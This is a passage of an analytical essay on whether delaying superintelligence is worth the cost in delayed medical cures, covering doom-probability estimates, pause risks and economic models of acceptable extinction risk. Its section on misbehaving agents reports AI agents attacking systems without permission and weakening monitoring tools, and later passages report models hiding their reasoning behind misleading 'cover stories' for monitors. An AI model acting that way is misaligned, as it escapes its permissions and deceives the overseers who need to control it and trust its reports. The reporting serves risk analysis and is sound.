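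Delaying a release sets research back far less. If a company holds a model back for six months, other researchers go six months without that model's improvements over the previous one. The company can still give selected hospitals and laboratories supervised access. But the delay doesn't protect against a model that does harm before its release.

Restrictions on dangerous uses mostly affect research on dangerous organisms. For example, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data. That makes the model less useful both to a would-be attacker and to someone designing a vaccine.

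A slowdown would delay the next AlphaFold only if it covered all AI research. A commenter on the forum post *The costs of caution* argued that caution about large language models need not delay medicine now, but conceded that such a model might one day automate medical research. Advocates of speed are counting on that possibility. But they cannot blame every kind of slowdown for the full 62 million deaths a year, because a safety test that delays one release by a month might barely delay medicine.

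### Differential development and the safety of narrow AI

Differential technological development means speeding up protective and beneficial technologies while slowing dangerous ones. The order of inventions can matter a great deal. In one of Nielsen's examples, long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective missile shield comes first. In medicine, the policy would mean spending more on vaccines, diagnostic tests and narrow AI for drug design while holding back more powerful general systems.

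Useful and harmful technologies are often hard to separate. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the two are so closely related that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs".

AI tools for biology can be misused. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers took a drug-discovery model designed to avoid toxic molecules and made it look for them instead. The paper also cites a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Of the leading tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, so nobody can reliably withdraw them or monitor their use. Safeguards that work for general models work poorly for biological ones. Leaving dangerous data out of training is only a partial fix, because other researchers have partly restored the missing ability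 in one biological model, Evo 2, with further training.

Narrow AI is also much safer in that it can't overpower its makers. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, doesn't make plans or act on them. The danger is that people might misuse it, but they would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested, though they warn that the barriers are shrinking. An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people, but killing everyone would be much harder.

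Relying on narrow AI tools would remove most of the takeover risk but leave much of the misuse risk. Governments would still need other protections, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

### What general models add

Advocates can reply that narrow tools do only a small part of a scientist's job. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, but a scientist still has to decide which protein matters, plan experiments and work out why experiments fail. General models have begun to do some of this. CRISPR-GPT, a system of language-model agents, helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. BioMARS, which combines similar agents with a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people do by hand. GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude have designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests, which until recently was a job for specialised software.

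These examples are good evidence that medicine benefits from general AI, but weak evidence that it needs superintelligence, because the models behind them all fall well short of it. A ban on larger training runs would leave these models in use, and researchers could spend years finding better ways to apply them.

Another reply is that the same investment funds both general AI and the specialized AI used in biology. AlphaFold came from a company trying to build general intelligence, and biologists train their models on chips that manufacturers developed largely for the wider AI market. Javorsky, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks the race to build it takes money away from medicine. She compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with a projected $540 billion of private spending on superintelligence in 2026,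 and says biotech's share of funding is at a 20-year low.

Stopping the race would not send that money to cancer research, though. Investors back AI because they expect large profits, and most would look for them elsewhere. A 1% tax on the spending would raise $5.4 billion, three quarters of the cancer institute's budget, but only while the spending lasted.

Ageing is the hardest case for the critics. Bostrom says technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow, and hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. One commenter on his paper objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The objection is fair, because the claim that the cures need superintelligence depends on that probability, but critics who expect narrow tools to be enough haven't estimated it either.

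Javorsky would say that both sides overrate intelligence. She points to missing data and slow experiments, which Amodei also concedes, and adds that bodies evolved to resist rapid change. She cites estimates that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, while annual drug approvals stayed roughly flat. That growth is also a reason to want an AI that can read the medical literature, since no person could keep up with it. But if she is right about the other obstacles, superintelligence would struggle with ageing too.

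She disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, who accept that superintelligence could bring the cures much sooner. They think waiting means giving up something of enormous value to avoid an even greater danger, but if she is right, patients would give up much less. A critic who draws on both views has to decide how much patients would lose by waiting.

### The case of Alzheimer's disease

The answer can vary even within one illness, such as Alzheimer's disease. The best approved drugs only slow it. In the main trial of lecanemab, an antibody that clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, patients declined 27% more slowly than those on placebo over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Researchers still disagree about how much of the damage amyloid causes.

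Current general-purpose AI models could already reanalyse data from failed trials, look for existing drugs worth testing, and help doctors find suitable volunteers. But this work might not reveal why the neurons die.

Narrow tools could design antibodies that enter the brain more easily. They could also learn to identify people from scans and blood tests years before they fall ill, while a drug could still protect most of their neurons. But a tool for designing drugs needs a target, and researchers have spent decades pursuing targets that led to weak drugs or none.

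Superintelligence might find the right target by spotting a chain of causes that people had missed and designing experiments to confirm it. It would still have to wait years to learn whether a preventive drug worked. Bostrom imagines it also regrowing a patient's lost neurons. Weaker tools seem least likely to achieve this, so the claim that cures need superintelligence is most plausible here. But new neurons would not hold the memories that the old connections stored, so a patient might regain the ability to form memories without recovering the lost ones.

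Dementia kills about 2.1 million people a year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths ten years sooner than weaker tools, the slower route would lead to 21 million more deaths, equal to about 0.25% of humanity. Counting deaths alone, the slower route would be better if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.25 percentage points. That threshold rises with every other disease that weaker tools would be slower to cure.

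### Protection against other catastrophes

Bostrom adds that, beyond curing disease, aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid war, counter new biological weapons and manage other dangerous technologies. If so, delaying superintelligence would leave humanity exposed to those existential risks for longer.

The value of this protection depends on how large the other risks are. If they have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, and superintelligence would eliminate them, each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. That is much less than the 0.75 points of risk that preventing a year's deaths from all causes would justify. If the other risks were 1% a year, they would outweigh all the deaths medicine could prevent.

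Superintelligence brings the benefit only if it is aligned, the people directing it want to protect everyone, and it helps defenders more than attackers. Nielsen expects it to hasten the discovery of "recipes for ruin", meaning simple instructions that an ordinary person could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. Some of these might be extremely hard to defend against. Scher and colleagues add that even when defenders win in the end, attackers may be ahead for a while.

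*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some of the dangers will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and Bostrom accepts that specialised AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons. Faster AI progress would bring both the weapons and the protection sooner. It would reduce the danger only if it shortened the time between them, or if the protection came first. Natural dangers such as asteroids don't arrive any sooner when AI speeds up, so delay clearly leaves us exposed to them for longer, but the chance of one killing everyone in any given year is tiny.

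## How large the danger is and whether waiting lowers it

Debates about delay often conflate how dangerous it would be to launch superintelligence today with how much safer the launch would be after a year's wait. Häggström separates the two in *Full speed ahead!*, an attack on Bostrom's case for speed. The first is the probability of doom if developers launch now. The second is the safety progress rate, the fraction by which safety research lowers that probability each year.

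A delay can be worthwhile when the danger is low and pointless when it is high. Suppose launching AI today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and so little is known about making it safer that a year's work would lower the chance by only a quarter of a percentage point, to 49.75%. Counting only deaths, and assuming a safe launch would have prevented all those that occur during the year, the delay would have to lower the chance by about 0.38 points to make up for them. If the chance were 10% and a year's work lowered it to 8%, the reduction would be two points, when about 0.7 would be enough.

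The starting level of danger still matters, because it limits how much waiting can reduce it and affects whether anyone should launch at all. But a 50% danger is not by itself a reason to wait a year.

### Estimates of the catastrophe probability

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The same paper reports a similar survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard, whose mean answer was 50.5% before the event. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried already, so that figure is a poor guide to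 what experts think.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In an earlier tournament, held between June and October 2022 and described in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median forecast on a similar question was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

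Individuals disagree far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Of two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton estimates 10 to 20% and Yoshua Bengio 20%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others are for any permanent loss of control. Amodei's 10 to 25%, which Scher and colleagues quote, is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", an outcome that billions of people might survive.

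People who accept the low estimates of the danger have little reason to wait. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 attempt to find out why informed people disagree about it. The project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Neither group moved much towards the other. But their median estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity at some point in the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%. So a good part of the disagreement was about timing, and AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected in 2023.

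Expert opinion doesn't settle how large the danger is either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Their estimates may be low for that reason. Researchers who know these ideas best often went into AI safety because they already found the arguments convincing, which could bias their estimates upwards.

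Surveys cannot replace a record of past cases. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery fails on this point, because a surgeon can tell a heart patient how many earlier patients died during the operation. Nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, and if a launch killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, and it is unclear how far that skill extends to forecasts for 2100.

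Most of these figures also don't show how risky a launch would be now compared with later, which is what matters in deciding whether to delay. A forecast for 2100 includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence and the effect of any precautions the forecaster expects. Someone who thinks a launch today would carry a 40% risk, but expects ten years of safety work to halve it, would forecast 20%. If developers cited that 20% as a reason to skip the safety work, they would be taking what the forecaster considers a 40% risk.

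### What the misbehaving agents show

In 2026 several developers reported that AI agents had attacked computer systems without permission or weakened the tools for monitoring them. The Hugging Face incident is the best known, but Amodei writes that similar, less severe cases happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. After reviewing its own cases, Anthropic concluded in September that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. It found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI said in October that two of its cases might be benign cases of agents being too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

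These cases are good evidence that current training doesn't reliably keep agents within their instructions. They are also relevant to the takeover scenario, because some of these agents treated security barriers as mere obstacles to their task.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen from the number of small ones because they have records of both. Nobody has a comparable rule for AI, and we can't calculate a rate from a list of incidents without knowing how often agents behaved well. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that would leave nearly everyone alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause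 an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The same panel put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then at 5%, even with rapid progress.

Employees at AI companies have seen unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources also said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous and the report includes no test results, so outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were. Still, the employees' companies would profit from a release, so their doubts are harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

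### Why evidence of ability counts on both sides

An AI able to end most disease would have to understand living things better than any biologist does and carry out long projects with little help. An AI with those abilities could also design a new pathogen or evade supervision. Amodei writes that because AI captures the power of cognition, it can do great good and great harm, "much like the human mind itself".

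The symmetry objection is that an advocate who takes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that cures are coming should also take it as a sign that dangerous AI is coming. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will soon be strong enough to end disease, and that an AI of that strength would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The chance of getting the cures is then 24% and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. If a run of impressive results raises the 30% to 90%, the two chances become 72% and 18%. Both have tripled, but the ratio is still four to one, so the case for going ahead is no better than before. Evidence about the 20%, such as a test of whether developers can control a strong model, would change that ratio.

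The objection also applies to critics who dismiss the cures as hype while warning that AI will kill everyone, because an AI too weak to understand Alzheimer's disease would probably be too weak to overthrow humanity.

AI's benefits and dangers don't grow at exactly the same pace. So far AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check its answers, which helps more with breaking into computers than with testing drugs on patients. Some of the dangers could therefore arrive years before the cures. But killing everyone would also require work in the physical world, where an AI would face some of the same delays as a drug company.

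### How much a year of waiting might help

According to Amodei, the question about any pause was always what developers would do with the extra time. He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong.

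He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he gives no number. If that meant halving the danger in two years, the safety progress rate would be about 29% a year. Starting from a 10% risk, the two-year wait would then remove five percentage points, more than the roughly 1.4 needed to justify it. At a rate of 2% a year, the same wait would remove only 0.4 points and would not be worthwhile.

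The next table shows the rate of safety progress at which a one-year delay breaks even, assuming that only deaths count, that AI would prevent all of them, and that each estimate is the risk of launching today.

| Catastrophe probability | Who has given roughly this figure | Fall needed in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Sceptics in the 2023 collaboration | No fall is enough |
| 5% | The median AI researcher in 2023 | 14% |
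| 10% | The median expert in 2026, for rapid progress | 7% |
| 20% | Bengio | 3% |
| 50% | Irving | 0.8% |

If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the risk would have to fall only about half as much to justify waiting. The argument about how fast safety improves matters most to people whose views fall between the two ends of the table.

Nobody has measured that rate, because nobody can measure the danger itself. Developers can count how often a model cheats in tests, but the count may fall because the model has improved or because it has learned to recognise a test. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or its full ability. Mills reports that there are already signs of this. Developers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they act, but sources said the most advanced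 internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If models get better at this faster than researchers get better at catching it, tests could become less informative each year.

The expert panel's forecasts of 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress may be the closest thing to evidence that slowing down helps. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But the eight-point gap isn't all due to extra time, because the institute's scenarios also differ in what AI can do. In 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, so the slow scenario also has fewer cures.

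The value of closing that gap depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If it killed just over a tenth of humanity, eight percentage points of risk would mean expected deaths of about 0.8% of humanity, which is how many people die from all causes in a year. If it killed everyone, the same eight points would mean almost eleven years' worth of deaths.

### Whether safety work needs stronger models

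Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is ready to launch. Until then, researchers can only study weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. If he is right, a year of waiting does much more for safety after the system exists than before. Pausing too early could even do harm, because people might decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

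Amodei's remarks about 2023 support this. A year-long pause then would have used up some of the public's patience when researchers could learn little from the existing models. But the same argument could be made every year, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's.

The windfall also depends on researchers being able to study the finished system safely. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", after which many existing safety methods would stop working. The best time to pause would then be shortly before models reach that point, but nobody knows when that will be. Pausing a year too early could lead to up to 62 million deaths, while waiting a year too long might make the pause useless.

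The effect of a pause also depends on what it stops. A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it to build a stronger one, so the danger could grow during the pause. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

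If the companies can't release their best models safely, patients will have to wait for safety research before those models can help them, and faster progress on safety would bring cures sooner. Patients could benefit without a public release if a company used its strongest models for medical research in-house, as some of the Axios sources favour, but the company would still have to control the models.

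Waiting could also give institutions time to form, though a six-month pause wouldn't help much if they take four years. Amodei proposes that companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others can verify the companies' promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. The panel's median expert thought there was an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

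Better institutions may not be enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that he asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that careful management will be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, much of the danger would remain until researchers made more basic discoveries, and a year or two of good practice would reduce it less than Amodei hopes.

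### How a pause could backfire

Even if a well-run pause would lower the danger, a badly run one might raise it. Bostrom lists fourteen ways this could happen, including pointless bureaucracy, economic recession and the growth of a totalitarian system to enforce the pause. Four of the most serious are that AI development moves elsewhere, armies take it over, computing power builds up and causes a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and the pause never ends.

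If one company or country stops, others may continue, and they may be less careful. Anthropic, Amodei's company, has said that a pause by a single developer "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. A leader that stops alone can gain no more time than the length of its lead, which Bostrom puts at a few months.

Pause advocates mostly agree, which is why they want everyone to stop together. Scher and colleagues say a halt would need "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". Some industry leaders have moved in that direction. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he would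 use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the shared metric.

Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. If the leading companies design the limit, it might protect their position as well as the public. On China, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain it and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That supports a short slowdown, but a long enough one would use up any fixed lead.

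**Militarisation.** Governments might halt AI development at companies but exempt their own armed forces. Bostrom fears that this would shift research towards weapons, move it out of public view and perhaps leave alignment to less competent people. The exemption could also help a small group seize power.

A pause could allow no exemption, and Bostrom accepts that an international ban with effective inspections might avoid the problem. Military developers would need many chips too, so inspectors could check whether the biggest computing centres were idle. But governments rarely let foreign inspectors into secret military sites, and this may be the hardest of the four problems to solve. Advocates of a pause can point out that armies will also get stronger AI without one.

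AI capabilities could jump when a ban on large training runs ended. Manufacturers might go on making chips during the ban, and researchers might go on finding better methods, so developers could then use the new chips and methods all at once. Suppose the computing power available for training triples every year. After a three-year ban, a developer could train a model with 27 times as much as before. Without a ban, developers would have reached the same level in the same three years. On these assumptions, the ban would delay neither the danger nor the cures, and researchers would lose the chance to study the two models that would have been built in between.

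The example assumes that companies keep buying chips as fast as before. That seems unlikely if they can't use them for training, although they would still need some to run existing models. Governments could also lift the limit in stages, so that developers had to test each larger model before training the next. A permanent speed limit would work similarly, and one of Amodei's principles for legislation is a limit to stop AI from improving itself too quickly. Better methods are harder to control than chips because a few researchers can develop them in private. A long pause might last until someone could build a dangerous model on an ordinary computer, and then, as Bostrom notes, nobody could enforce it.

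A short pause could become permanent without anybody deciding that it should. Each time the launch date arrived, people might prefer to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The decision-makers might also always be healthy people with decades to live, who would gain from waiting even if the old and sick would not.

A fixed end date would help keep a pause from becoming endless, since governments would have to act to extend it. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this as long as several developers could build the technology. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

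The earlier estimate was that never launching superintelligence would lead to extra deaths equal to about 8% of humanity. On that estimate, a 5% chance that a pause became permanent would mean expected deaths equal to about 0.4% of humanity, roughly as many as die from all causes in half a year. The figure would be several times higher if only superintelligence could end ageing.

A pause that covers every country is the best way to keep careless developers from moving their work elsewhere, but it is also more likely to become permanent, because no competitor's progress would force it to end. A pause among a few leading companies would end when others caught up, though it might last only a few months. Advocates who want several years of safety work need something closer to the worldwide pause, so they also need a way to end it that doesn't depend on competition.

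## How much extinction risk economic models accept

Economists have worked out how high a probability of catastrophe would be worth accepting if the only choice were to launch powerful AI now or never. In the best-known attempt, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford University weighed faster economic growth and longer lives against a chance of human extinction. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, followed in 2024.

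Jones imagines a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, counting later years for less. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but the launch has a one-off probability δ of killing everyone immediately. If U stands for total welfare, the planner should launch when (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI). The highest acceptable risk is therefore

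δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

If AI raised the value of the future from 100 to 125, for example, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 100/125, or 20%. At that risk, launching AI now and never launching it have the same expected value.

To compare deaths with economic gains, Jones needs a dollar value for a year of life. Estimates for the United States put the value of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, about six times what the average American consumes annually.

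### Risk aversion and the ceiling on welfare

An extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Risk aversion, written as gamma or γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones uses a standard formula for the welfare a person gets from a year of life:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and ū is a constant chosen so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. With γ at 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. Today's average American gets 6 units of welfare a year. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9. Welfare can't exceed 7, a sixth more than today, however much consumption grows.

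Economists call this bounded utility, because welfare has a ceiling. With γ at 1, the formula becomes 6 + log c, which has no ceiling. A person who consumed 55 times as much would then get 10 units of welfare. The table shows the highest extinction risk that Jones's planner would accept in each case.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
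|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When AI only makes people richer, the extinction risk a planner would accept depends almost entirely on γ, which measures risk aversion. A planner with γ just above 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for 10% growth. With γ = 2, the planner would refuse a 5% risk for the same growth, and an 8% risk even for infinite consumption. With γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, an implication Jones finds unappealing. Most estimates of people's actual risk aversion are above 1, so the results for higher γ are more realistic.

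### Why longer life changes the answer

The cutoffs rise sharply if AI also halves mortality from 1% of people a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. At γ = 2, the planner's total welfare per person is 325 units without AI, 341.7 with faster growth alone, and 458.0 with faster growth and longer lives. The cutoff is therefore 4.9% (1 − 325/341.7) with faster growth alone and 29% (1 − 325/458.0) with both. Longer lives without faster growth would justify a risk of about 26%, so faster growth adds only about three percentage points.

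Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change how many years people live. Extra consumption improves each year by less and less as that year's welfare approaches its ceiling, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's welfare, however rich the person already is.

His simplest example assumes no discounting, the same number of births each year, and a fixed lifespan. If AI doubles that lifespan and humanity survives, the future is worth twice as much. If δ is the probability of extinction, the planner breaks even when (1 − δ) × 2 = 1, so a risk of up to 50% is acceptable.

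The cutoff in the main model is nearer 25% because the planner discounts later years. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) gives an example with a 1% discount rate and 1% mortality. Each year then counts for about 2% less than the one before, so a life is worth about 50 undiscounted years. Halving mortality lowers the 2% to 1.5% and raises the value of a life to about 67 years. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25%.

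This is the strongest formal support for the solve-everything argument, but it depends on AI producing medical advances that lengthen lives. Advocates who promise abundance without longer lives can cite only the cutoffs in the two columns where mortality stays the same.

### Planners who care more about the future

A planner who puts more weight on the distant future accepts less extinction risk if AI only raises consumption, but more if AI also reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%.

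The planner's effective discount rate is the ordinary discount rate minus the birth rate plus the mortality hazard. In this example, it is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant stream of welfare is worth one year's welfare divided by that rate, so the future is worth about 182 years' welfare without AI and 2,000 with it. Because the future with AI is worth eleven times as much, the planner will accept a large risk of extinction for a chance at it.

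Much of the larger future consists of the lives of people not yet born. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, forever. The equations still give a 29% cutoff if nobody else is ever born and the planner discounts the remaining years of people now alive at 1% a year. If the planner didn't discount those years at all, the cutoff would be about 52%. Without births, the cutoff could reach 91% only if the planner valued later years more than earlier ones.

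harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tried several ways of valuing population size, supposing that AI would raise population growth from 1% a year to 2%. The acceptable risk ranged from 8% to 52%. Which of these to use depends on the ethics of future generations, which economics cannot settle.

### How far the health gain can be trusted

Jones assumes that AI would halve mortality. He mentions AI's work on protein folding and drug discovery but doesn't forecast how discoveries will get through trials and reach patients. Smaller reductions in mortality give much lower risk cutoffs. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, cutting mortality by a quarter would justify a risk of about 17%, and cutting it by a tenth would justify less than 10%.

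Halving mortality would also add far fewer years in reality than in the model, where a person's chance of dying is the same at 20 as at 90. An adult's real chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving it at every age would give people the death rates of someone about eight years younger. A person with 40 years left would then have about 48, and AI would have to slow ageing itself to double lifespans. Without discounting, the gain from 40 years to 48 would justify an extinction risk of about 17% (1 − 40/48).

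Jones assumes that mortality without AI stays at 1% forever, but ordinary medicine would improve too. If ordinary medicine could immediately cut mortality to 0.75%, and AI could cut it to 0.5%, the cutoff would fall from 29% to about 18%. Real progress would be more gradual, so the effect would be smaller.

### Other assumptions about the two futures

The assumed growth rate without AI matters mainly when AI's only benefit is higher consumption. If consumption would grow by 4% a year without AI, instead of 2%, the cutoff at γ = 2 halves to 2.4%. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff falls only from 29% to 27%.

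Jones also assumes that a world without AI has no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". If risky technologies already exist, further progress can reduce the danger by producing solutions sooner, or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. If humanity otherwise faced a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and a successful launch removed it, the cutoff for growth alone in Jones's model would roughly double, to 9.6%. If AI added new dangers after a successful launch, the cutoff would fall.

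Jones also assumes that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. For a selfish individual the two are the same, since each means a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, because if only 10% die, the survivors can raise children and rebuild. Jones acknowledges this and says it could justify lower cutoffs. A planner who considered extinction twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths would accept half the risk, or 14.5% instead of 29%.

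A planner acting for the whole world needs a scale that isn't based on American figures. At γ = 2, welfare falls to zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people consume less than that, so the formula implies that their lives are worse than death, and they would surely disagree. The choice of scale can change the answer enormously.

### A far stricter answer

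Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question but leave out gains in health. They suppose that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that the planner discounts at 3%. At γ = 1.5, the planner would accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it were below 0.28%, while at γ = 1 the limit would be about 45%. They also consider an AI that serves people well for a time and then kills everyone. At γ = 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away.

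The 0.28% is so low largely because the model sets welfare to zero at bare subsistence. The results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5, people therefore already have 99.5% of the greatest possible welfare, and growth can add almost nothing. In Jones's model at γ = 2, the average American has 86% of the maximum.

For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, that ratio would put subsistence at one dollar a year, which is hard to believe. If today's consumption were 50 times subsistence instead, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 9%. That cutoff still implies that a planner should avoid large gambles for the sake of wealth, but no longer that AI must be almost perfectly safe.

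### When safety can improve

Jones's cutoff compares launching now with never launching. He notes that it may be better to wait while the risk can still be lowered, and to apply the cutoff only once it can't. Suppose, in his model, that the risk today is 20%, γ is 2, and AI would bring both 10% growth and halved mortality. The cutoff is then 29%, so launching now is better than never launching, but waiting a year would be better still if it lowered the risk to less than about 19.7%. A risk below the cutoff is therefore not enough to justify launching now.

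In a simpler version of Jones's model, the planner can run the AI for some years and then switch it off. Each year it runs, consumption grows by 10% and there is a 1% risk of extinction. Jones found that the planner should run it for 40 years at γ = 1, taking a total risk of one in three, but for only 4.5 years at γ = 2, taking a risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the planner should never switch it on. Houlden added pauses to this version, after first allowing ordinary growth of 2% a year while the AI is off. For a planner with γ just above 1, that growth cut the best running time from 37 years to 15.

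Next, Houlden supposed that a six-month pause would lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and that the AI would raise growth to 30%. The pause was worthwhile only if risk aversion was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell by the larger amount. At best, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%. More risk-averse planners would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so a slightly lower yearly risk would benefit them little.

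Houlden also looked for the best length of pause if the yearly risk fell by 10% or 20% with each year of waiting. He originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if risk fell fast and either risk aversion or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had settled on pause lengths that were better than similar lengths but not the best overall. The corrected code recommends a pause in some cases where the original did not. The post still shows the old table, so the zero-length pauses in it are not good evidence against pausing. The pause model also leaves out longer lives, so a pause in the model delays wealth but not cures.

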